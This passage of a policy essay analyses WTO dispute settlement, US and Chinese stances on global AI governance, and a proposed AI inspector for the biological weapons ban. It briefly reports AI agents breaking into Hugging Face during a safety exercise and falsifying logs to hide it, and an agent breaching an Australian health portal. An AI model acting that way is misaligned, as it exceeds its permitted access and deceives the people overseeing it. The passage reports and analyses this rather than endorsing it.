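Complainants usually win at the WTO. As a complainant, the United States had won 85.4% of its cases by March 2019, compared with an average of 84.4% for all members, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Keeps Winning WTO Cases, Despite Claim of Anti-U.S. Bias* (2019). As a defendant it lost 89%, and Kucik puts the average for all members at 92%. One common measure counts a government as the winner if it proves even one of its claims. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020) points out that such a winner may have lost the claims it cared about most.

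The similar percentages suggest that the judges did not single out Americans, but they do not rule it out. If a court became hostile to one country, others would start to bring weaker cases against it, and might still win about nine in ten. The bias would then appear in the number of cases against that country, and the number against the United States is high. By Kucik's count, members had sued it 154 times, more often than the European Union and China combined. But about two-thirds of the disputes against it involved trade remedies, according to Chatham House, and the United States uses those a great deal. The win rate cannot show whether the United States broke these rules unusually often or the judges had made them too strict.

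Colares, in *A theory of WTO adjudication*, found that complainants won about 90% of disputes between 1995 and 2007 regardless of who the parties were, and argued that the rules had developed in a biased way. If he is right, the court favoured one side of the argument about trade but no particular country.

The trade representative's report overstates how often the United States lost. It says the WTO ruled against American measures five to six times a year, apparently by applying a 90% loss rate to all 155 complaints, including many that never reached a ruling. Public Citizen (2019), a campaign group itself critical of the WTO, counted 71 losses in 79 cases, or about three losses a year.

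The United States had also lost most of the cases brought against it when it was content with the system. In the WTO's first five years, the country won 1 case and lost 6 as a defendant, and won 13 and lost 2 as a complainant. *World Trade Organization*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the United States had gained more than it had lost.

### The substitute court

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise that, in disputes with each other, they won't block rulings by appealing to the WTO's appeal court, which can no longer hear cases. Appeals instead go to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, whose award is binding. The United States could not block the arrangement because it rests on an article of the existing treaty that lets WTO members settle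 disputes by arbitration.

Cambodia became the 62nd member in 2026, bringing the arrangement's share of world trade to 60.4%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The European Union and its member states make up 28 of the 62 members. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined.

The MPIA had resolved only two appeals by March 2026 (WTO, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). In the first, Colombia largely lost to the European Union over duties on frozen chips, and it promised to comply although it disagreed with the award (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, thinks the number of appeals matters less than the members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to the defunct court. She is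 probably right, since a losing country that cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle. But the promise does not bind the United States, which made the arrangement necessary.

Okonjo-Iweala also calls it a myth that the wider system has stopped functioning, in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Members had still brought 55 new cases by October 2026 since the paralysis began, but that is only about eight a year, down from more than twenty a year before the paralysis. Hillman told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that governments had filed nearly 600 cases since 1995.

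Reform has made little progress. Members missed their own end-of-2024 deadline for repairing dispute settlement, and a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges. The United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

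### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. It describes many as promoting "global governance", a phrase that American officials have also used to reject international control of AI. According to the American Society of International Law, Secretary of State Marco Rubio also gave more ordinary reasons, calling some of the organisations redundant, mismanaged or ineffective.

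JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel reviews research and cannot oblige a government to do anything, so a leading power might also leave a shared AI that only advised, if it disliked the advice. The WTO, which can issue binding rulings, is not on the list. The United States has less need to leave the WTO while it can block any ruling against its tariffs by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case.

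### Whether a fixed text would help

The Appellate Body lost the support of the United States even though most WTO members valued it enough to ask 102 times for its restoration. A shared AI could be just as useful and lose a leading power's support in the same way, if that power decided the AI had begun to make rules instead of applying them.

Much would depend on what the AI needed from its members to keep running. Somebody would have to pay for its computers, renew its licence and approve its updates. If each renewal required everyone's consent, any member could shut the AI down by doing nothing. If a majority could renew it, the leading power could not block the renewal but could still leave, and the remaining members would have something like the MPIA.

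Proposals for treaty-following AI would bind the system to a text that states have agreed to. Such a system would address most of the procedural complaints. It could decide an appeal within a day, would have no term of office to outstay, and could keep to the questions the parties asked.

It would not settle what "public body" means. Designers could tell the AI to leave unclear points alone, but it would then have to judge which points are unclear, which is what the zeroing dispute was about. They could have it send such points back to governments, but WTO members can already adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority and have never done so. Or the AI could choose the most natural reading, but the losing state would then blame the AI's makers instead of the judges.

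An AI judge might strengthen the American objection to precedent. If it reads a clause the same way every time, each ruling becomes a precedent, including for states that took no part in the case.

States could, however, test an AI on thousands of invented disputes before signing a treaty, which they cannot do with judges. With such tests, American negotiators might have learned in 1994 that many state-owned firms would fall outside the subsidy rules, and asked for different wording. But negotiators often leave a phrase vague because they cannot agree on a clearer one, so the tests might leave them with no treaty. The tests would also miss any issue nobody thought to include. When a new kind of case arose, someone would have to decide whether to update the AI, and a state that expected to lose from the update would have much the same reason to block it as the United States had to block new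 judges.

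## The United States and China on global AI governance

The United States objected to the WTO's appeal court because foreign judges had made rules that Congress never approved. The Trump administration makes the same objection about AI, although no international body yet has the power to make such rules. China seems to take the opposite position and wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. But as of December 2026, neither country has offered to let anyone else make binding decisions about its AI. They have agreed only to discuss the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents.

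### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Telegraph India reported. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The administration now calls all AI "superintelligence" or "SI", including systems far less capable than humans. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had urged international cooperation at the same meeting, so Kratsios was not simply repeating the industry's position.

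One of his reasons is a fear of central control. In New Delhi he said that AI would not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". The argument is better than the word "globalist" suggests. A body that could stop any country from building a dangerous AI would have to monitor every large data centre and punish anyone who disobeyed. Many of the governments that chose its leaders would not be democracies. If it became tyrannical, nobody could flee to a country beyond its reach, and no rival would be strong enough to resist it. When countries regulate separately, one country's bad rule does limited damage, and its citizens can see that other countries do better.

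Kratsios also appeals to democracy. He told the Council that the "American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and he advised other countries to do the same. Americans who dislike a federal rule on AI can vote against the politicians who passed it, but they could not vote out an international official.

This argument does not help foreigners whom American AI harms. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Australians had no vote on how an American company should test its agents. The administration is also selective about which American representatives should regulate AI. Chatham House notes that Trump has tried to prevent states from passing their own rules.

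The last reason is that the United States is ahead. Kratsios told the Council that this lead lets the country keep the technology "moving safely and responsibly", so there was no need for a pause or new global structures. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said in November, "whoever wins SI wins". A country that expects to win has a good alternative to an agreement. Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to accept international limits when it can choose to regulate its companies at home.

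The strength of this reason depends on how dangerous it is to refuse. In the earlier example, a hegemon that could usually leave a shared AI needed 88% confidence in it to join. If its leaders thought that refusing carried a 9% chance of disaster and that joining would remove the danger, they would need only about 50% confidence. Kratsios in effect puts the danger close to zero. If he is right, the United States should refuse, but an administration with the same interests that was more pessimistic about AI could reasonably accept.

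In June 2026 the administration offered other countries an alternative to global governance. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he criticised "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should control every layer of its own technology, and preferred "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. On this view, a small country that makes one excellent component and buys the rest from its allies is better off than one that spends its budget copying last year's chips. More than 20 countries support the initiative.

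This is sensible economic advice for most countries, since few could afford the whole supply chain. But a country can contribute to many breakthroughs and still need a foreign government's permission to buy chips, which is not sovereignty in the usual sense.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that created two bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe research findings but cannot tell governments how to respond. The other body is a forum where governments, companies and researchers "discuss international cooperation, share best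 practices and lessons learned", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than seventy countries did not vote. China voted in favour, along with many American allies. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of its members are Americans.

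The American vote is more informative than the Chinese one. A government gives up very little by supporting a panel that can only write reports, so China's vote is weak evidence that it would accept anything stronger. The United States voted against even the lowest degree of delegation. The panel regulates nothing, so fear of a tyrannical world regulator cannot fully explain the American vote. American officials may think that advice turns into rules over time. Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", and there is some basis for that worry in the Appellate Body's use of its own precedents.

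The Global Dialogue has moved slowly. After months of consultations, it met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. Child protection was one of the themes that stood out. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the minimum that all of them will accept. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings of the priorities.

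A scientific panel could gain more authority if governments agreed to treat its findings as settled. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the science later. But they can still ignore the science or, like the United States, leave the panel.

### Whether China would let itself be bound

On 28 September 2026, five days after Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted a fair global system of AI governance with the UN in a central role. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he added that China was ready to continue its AI talks with the United States.

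China also wants an organisation of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate rules and standards. In June 2026 Christopher Landau, the American deputy secretary of state, dismissed both the "so-called" organisation and AI governance at the UN. A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). It is less clear how many have committed to the organisation. Nothing in Li's proposal suggested that the organisation could overrule its members, including China.

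China's support for global governance would mean more if China were willing to accept decisions it disliked and could not block. The forums it favours would not require this. It has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly it can often count on the votes of developing countries. It would have even more influence over an organisation it founded and hosted.

Verification is another obstacle. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its companies' training processes or *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. China has good reason to worry about copying, but without some such access, a common authority could not check much of what Chinese laboratories do. The Soviet Union took a similar position in 1946, when it wanted international control of atomic energy, with inspectors working within a system where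 it had a veto.

China's record outside AI is more mixed. It badly wanted access to foreign markets, and to get it, China joined the WTO and accepted a court that it could not veto. When the United States later disabled that court, China helped to build a substitute. But in 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to recognise the ruling although it had ratified the treaty under which the tribunal acted. China seems willing to be bound on trade and much less willing on territory and security. Many great powers behave this way, and AI matters to both trade and security.

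Some Chinese advisers favour common safety rules, at least if these do not slow China down. Amodei and Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for more caution in essays published on 30 November 2026, and Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong that week. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything. Gao wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on those in civil aviation.

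Aviation offers a model of common standards without a powerful central authority. A government can depart from an international standard if it notifies the UN's aviation agency, but other countries may then refuse to let its aircraft land. A similar arrangement for AI would leave each country in control of its own laboratories and let other countries keep out unsafe systems. It would work less well against an AI that could do damage in other countries without their permission to enter.

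On balance, the evidence suggests that China prefers forums where it has more influence. It does not prove that China would refuse to be bound, because nobody has made China a serious offer. Because the United States opposes global governance, China can also call for it with little risk that it will happen.

### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments have found it easier to deal with each other directly. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Trump and Xi Jinping announced a formal arrangement after their summit in Washington later that month.

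China's brief official announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), says the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's fact sheet has the same two items. The fact sheet also says both countries agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept writing "AI".

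Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

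Experts told VOA how the two governments might warn each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents so that it knew about them. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo's example is an AI agent that gets into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

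If an American company's AI agents shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would want to know whether Washington had ordered it. American officials could call to deny it, but if they called only after China had traced the attack, China would have little reason to believe them, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. A call before China had found the source would be more believable, because the United States would be admitting something it might have been able to hide. The channel is therefore most useful if each side reports its own accidents early, even though that is when it has the most reason to keep quiet.

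Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, which the September announcements had not mentioned, and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

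The United States and China can probably share methods for testing AI more easily than most other knowledge about it, because a rival that tests its systems better is less likely to cause an accident that affects everyone. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from comparing practices to agreeing on obligations, though each government could still enforce them at home.

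Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The two leaders may have reached this understanding, but either side could later deny it.

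The rivalry continued. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and described Chinese models as dangerous. Trump told reporters both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

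It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced a result. Even if they did meet, the dialogue depends on the trade talks. Both countries want those talks to continue, which could help the dialogue, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it.

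### Why middle powers want sovereign AI and common rules

*Middle powers*, countries that can build some AI but cannot compete with the leaders, have reason to fear both the United States and China. Many pay for *sovereign AI*, meaning computing power and AI systems under their own control. In 2024 Canada announced a 2 billion Canadian dollar programme to expand its computing capacity. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national AI models, and in January 2026 it dropped one, Naver Cloud, after criticism that its model used parts of a Chinese one. These programmes are small compared with the leaders' spending. For 2025, Chatham House reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and total AI investment of about $98 billion in China.

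The main motive is secure access to AI. Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that Trump had repealed the previous administration's export rule, which had put India in a "second tier" of countries. He meant this to show goodwill, but an Indian official could just as well conclude that a future president might bring the rule back.

A national AI programme cannot protect a country from every threat. A Canadian data centre would not stop an American AI agent from attacking a Canadian hospital, and Canada could not prevent an AI arms race by itself. Middle powers therefore also want common rules, which would restrain them less than the United States and China. In November 2026 the Netherlands and China issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري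 للذكاء الاصطناعي*. That month the Dutch government also announced a plan to enlarge its defence and technology industries by 40% by 2030, partly through autonomous systems.

These two policies can support each other. In the earlier example, an ordinary state with an outside option of 2 and only an even chance of leaving safely would need 87% confidence to join a shared AI. If its own AI programme doubled the outside option to 4 and raised its chance of leaving safely to nine in ten, it would need only 76% confidence, because it could fall back on its own systems if the shared one failed. A country with no AI of its own would have more to gain from joining but would find it much harder to leave.

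The two policies also compete mostly for political attention. Chatham House thinks anxiety about access has made middle powers less interested in strict governance. A government that depends on American chips may hesitate to demand rules that Washington opposes.

### How much authority each arrangement transfers

None of these arrangements goes beyond the lowest degree of delegation, and some delegate nothing. The bilateral dialogue and the incident channel let governments exchange information but give no task to a third party.

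| Arrangement | What it can do | Degree of delegation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and perhaps testing practices | None | Takes part | Takes part |
| Incident channel | Carry warnings that each side chooses to send | None | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN scientific panel | Report on research | Advising | Voted against its members | Voted for them |
| UN Global Dialogue | Hold discussions and summarise them | None | Rejects global governance | Supports a central UN role |
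| China's proposed organisation | Coordinate rules and standards | Advising at most, as proposed | Opposes it | Proposed it |

The incident channel could most easily grow into a delegation of authority. After a serious attack, the two governments might let a joint technical team, or an AI that both had tested, examine the records and determine where the attack came from. If they agreed beforehand to accept the finding, they would have delegated the authority to establish the facts. But either investigator would need access to company records, which could be false. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

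The understanding Bessent described would rule out a shared AI that ordered major military action by itself, since humans would have to take part in the decision. It would still allow an AI to advise the two leaders or check whether they had kept an agreement. Trump himself proposed using AI for verification in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

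## The proposal for an AI inspector of the biological weapons ban

On 23 September 2025, Trump said the United States would lead efforts to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". His administration rejects global governance of AI, but the proposal is compatible with that position. The administration objects to foreigners making rules about American AI, whereas the proposal would use AI to check whether countries keep a rule they have already accepted. This is probably the closest any great power has come to proposing a shared AI for security.

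### A treaty without inspectors

The convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). Members promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody inspects their laboratories. UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018) contrasted the convention's handful of administrators with the 500 staff of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can stop the complaint. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

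In the 1990s governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have made members declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving verification. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Nass gives a fuller list of objections, which she took from an AI chatbot: cheats could hide weapons work among legitimate research, inspectors could learn drug companies' trade secrets, and visits to American biodefence laboratories could reveal weaknesses or secret but legal work.

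An AI would make evasion only slightly harder. Under the convention, almost any germ or machine is legal if a country holds it for a peaceful purpose and in a suitable quantity, a principle that CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the "general purpose criterion". Because the same steel tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, an AI can't tell the purpose of a purchase from its record any better than a human inspector can, but it can compare far more records. A cheating government would have to keep its cover story consistent across budgets, purchases, staff lists and scientific papers. It could still hide a small programme in a military laboratory that published nothing and bought little.

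An AI that read only public information would not put trade secrets at risk, since nobody would have to visit a factory. It could expose them if it also read private records, such as companies' orders for synthetic DNA. One remedy would be to run the AI on the company's own computers and release only its conclusion, but other countries would then have to trust that the company had given it the real records.

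The objection about biodefence would mostly remain. An AI could avoid the intrusions that the United States objected to in 2001 by staying out of American military laboratories, but other countries would then have little reason to believe that these laboratories were harmless. A government would probably hide a weapons programme at a sensitive site of this kind.

### What the system could read and report

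The White House gave few details, so outside experts have had to imagine the system. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, gives one of the fuller descriptions. The system would start with the reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks that the convention's members are supposed to exchange every year. Countries file these in different languages and formats and leave a lot out. An AI could translate the reports, find gaps in them and compare them with patents, scientific papers, budgets, purchasing notices and public health data.

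An AI inspector would also draw on orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA usually check orders against lists of known dangerous germs and toxins, so they can miss a new sequence unlike anything on the list. An AI might estimate what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a partisan but detailed essay, also lists public genetic databases, trade in equipment, and sensors that test air and water as sources. After an outbreak, an AI could also help investigators judge whether someone had engineered the germ.

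In the Georgetown sketch, the AI would give human analysts leads but would not reach verdicts. It might report that an institute had stopped publishing on a dangerous germ just as its purchases rose. Such a silence can be a sign of secret weapons work, as it was in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. But a laboratory may also stop publishing because it has lost a grant, is seeking a patent or has moved to another subject.

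An AI that produced leads would only advise, but Trump's words "enforce" and "verification" suggest a stronger role. Governments would probably be more willing to let an AI settle a narrow technical question, such as whether the germ in an outbreak came from a laboratory, than whether a country has a weapons programme, which depends on what its government intends.

### Why most of the alarms would be false

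Violations are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent laboratories. Suppose 10,000 laboratories in the world could make a biological weapon, and 5 of them are doing so. If the AI detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 4 or 5 guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones. A flagged laboratory would have only about a 2% chance of being guilty.

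Engineers could set the system to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more violators. Even if it still caught 90% of violators, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200 innocent laboratories for half of its alarms to be true.

Further checks help much more. Suppose human analysts clear 95% of the innocent laboratories on the list. The remaining suspects then send a written reply with documents that others can check, and accept a visit if doubts remain. This second stage clears 90% of the innocent laboratories still on the list. Each stage also wrongly clears 10% of the guilty ones.

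| Stage | Guilty laboratories left | Innocent laboratories left | Chance that a suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| After the AI | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| After the analysts | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |
| After the reply and visit | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

The right of reply therefore improves accuracy as well as fairness. An innocent laboratory is usually the only party that knows the facts that would clear it, such as a cancelled grant or a vaccine contract. The later stages work this well only if they bring in new evidence, because analysts who saw the same records as the AI would tend to repeat its mistakes.

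Human judgement alone is not enough either. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for germ weapons. The claim came largely from an informant who had made it up. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no such factories, but the United States and its allies invaded the following month. A government that wanted a reason to attack could use an AI's false alarm in the same way, and the alarm might seem more impartial than an informant.

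Nobody could be sure of the detection rate in advance. Engineers would normally measure it on known cases, but historians know of only a few secret programmes since 1975, including those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and most of these predate the digital records an AI would read. Governments could instead ask experts to plant imaginary programmes in realistic records and see how many the AI found. This would test the AI only against tricks the experts had thought of.

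False accusations would also fall unevenly. If a quarter of the 10,000 laboratories were American, the United States could expect about 50 of the 200 false accusations, more than almost any other country. Differences in openness would make the imbalance worse. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that 113 members submitted their annual reports, but 74 of them restricted access. An AI that used only the public reports would have reports from only 39 of 189 countries, and it would find more to question in a country that published a lot than in one that published nothing. Members might then publish less, leaving the AI with poorer evidence.

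### Who would own the inspector

An American company would probably build the model if the United States led the project. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thinks the chance to export American AI could keep the administration interested. But that prospect would put off America's rivals. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, some governments are likely to resist any system that one country or company controls. China and Russia would want to know whether the model judged American and Chinese laboratories by the same standard, and AI models may well have national biases.

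The convention's own staff could run the system, but they have little money. A proposed working group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year, which CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) puts at roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget. The whole budget is therefore about $2 million, barely enough to hire a few leading AI engineers. If the United States paid for the computers and updates, it could later withdraw that funding.

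Whoever chose the data could bias the results without altering the model. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* warns that a government could plant false papers or purchase records to incriminate a rival or hide its own work. Classified intelligence might be more reliable, but other members could not check it. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports from inside the meetings, also worries that a shared AI trained on national secrets might leak them.

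Guthrie also doubts that countries would trust an AI if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. This problem seems easier to solve. Members would not need to understand every step of the AI's reasoning if it supplied the documents behind each alarm. A country accused of buying too much equipment could then show that the invoice was forged or that the machines had gone to a brewery.

A right to audit the model itself is harder to grant. Every member would want to check it for bias, but a government with its own copy could test cover stories until it found one the model did not flag. Members might settle for supervised tests, in which auditors from several countries give the model a limited number of cases and compare how it treats different nations. Small countries without AI experts would have to rely on someone else's auditors.

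A country accused by the AI inspector would need a way to dispute the alarm. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that the country should first receive a notice explaining the alarm and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could use the consultations that the convention already provides for.

Those consultations let members discuss a dispute but may not settle it. In September 2022 Russia called a formal meeting to accuse the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries heard American and Ukrainian experts answer the charges, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), which gives the American account. The members reached no common conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it.

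An AI inspector might have worsened the dispute over Ukrainian laboratories. The United States was funding laboratories there that held dangerous germs, for what it called public health work. A system that looked for unusual patterns could well have flagged this, and Russia would have quoted the alarm for years. Letting the accused country reply before the alarm was published would reduce the damage, but some member country would probably leak the alarm first.

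### Russia's welcome and the experts' doubts

Russia welcomed Trump's idea at once. Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, called it "brilliant in itself" and suggested that governments negotiate it and write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. The article describes this as a notable change of tone after Russia's accusations about Ukraine. But Russia gave up nothing by welcoming the idea, because the convention's members decide by consensus and a negotiated agreement would therefore give Russia a veto over the design.

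Fluegel found both strong scepticism and considerable enthusiasm among specialists about AI's usefulness, but none thought it could fill the gap in the convention by itself. He advised them to worry less about the technology and treat the speech as a political opening, because the United States had resisted verification for decades. The United States could, for example, give poorer countries AI tools to help them write their annual reports. This seems sensible, though such tools cannot verify what governments report about their own laboratories.

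The administration had taken no further action by 4 December 2025, when Fluegel's article appeared. An expert who had doubted the plan from the start argued in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that if the plan were real, officials would have produced concept notes, a working paper or at least a statement explaining it.

### What happened in Geneva

The convention's members met in Geneva that December. A working group had been discussing how to strengthen the treaty since 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. After five days it had got about two-thirds of the way through a 29-page draft. The members' annual meeting then opened on 15 December and closed the same day, because Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part.

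The United States presented its proposal at a lunchtime event that day, outside the formal talks. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is, how it could help against biological weapons and what this would mean for the convention. CBW Events thought DiNanno's presence showed high-level political interest but noted that many aspects were unresolved.

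The working group made more progress in 2026, though not on AI. In February its members agreed that the next review conference should create another group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to cover only the bans on having and acquiring weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many other members wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful biotechnology.

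In August negotiators agreed on almost all of the remaining text about what the new group would discuss, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. An AI that mostly flagged open countries would not meet that standard. The chairman warned that AI could now design viruses unknown in nature, but the daily reports of the session do not mention Trump's verification system.

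The American position is consistent if the administration wants a tool rather than an authority. Trump's speech blamed "many countries" for dangerous research, so he may have meant an American system that would monitor other countries. The United States would give up little sovereignty to such a system, especially if its findings were not binding. China, by contrast, called in November 2025 for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. China has not had to show how much inspection it would accept, because consensus on such a protocol is unlikely while the United States hesitates.

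Governments will next be able to decide at a review conference due in 2027, although Malone News expected the conference in 2026, with the American initiative as a centrepiece. Members are to set the dates at their meeting on 14–16 December 2026. The working group's last scheduled session, on 7–11 December 2026, is its final chance to agree on recommendations. Even if the conference accepts them, the new group would first study verification for several years. On the timetable Guthrie hopes for, substantive negotiations would begin only after the following review conference, in 2032.

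## Governments that give decisions to AI systems of their own

While the American plan for an AI inspector stalled, other governments were giving work to AI systems of their own. Albania promised to let one award public contracts. The United Arab Emirates is using AI to help draft its laws, and several armed forces are developing weapons that could choose their own targets. A government that gets good results from AI at home might trust a shared AI more easily. But a single state controls each of these systems and can switch it off, and no state could do that alone with a shared AI.

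### Albania's AI minister

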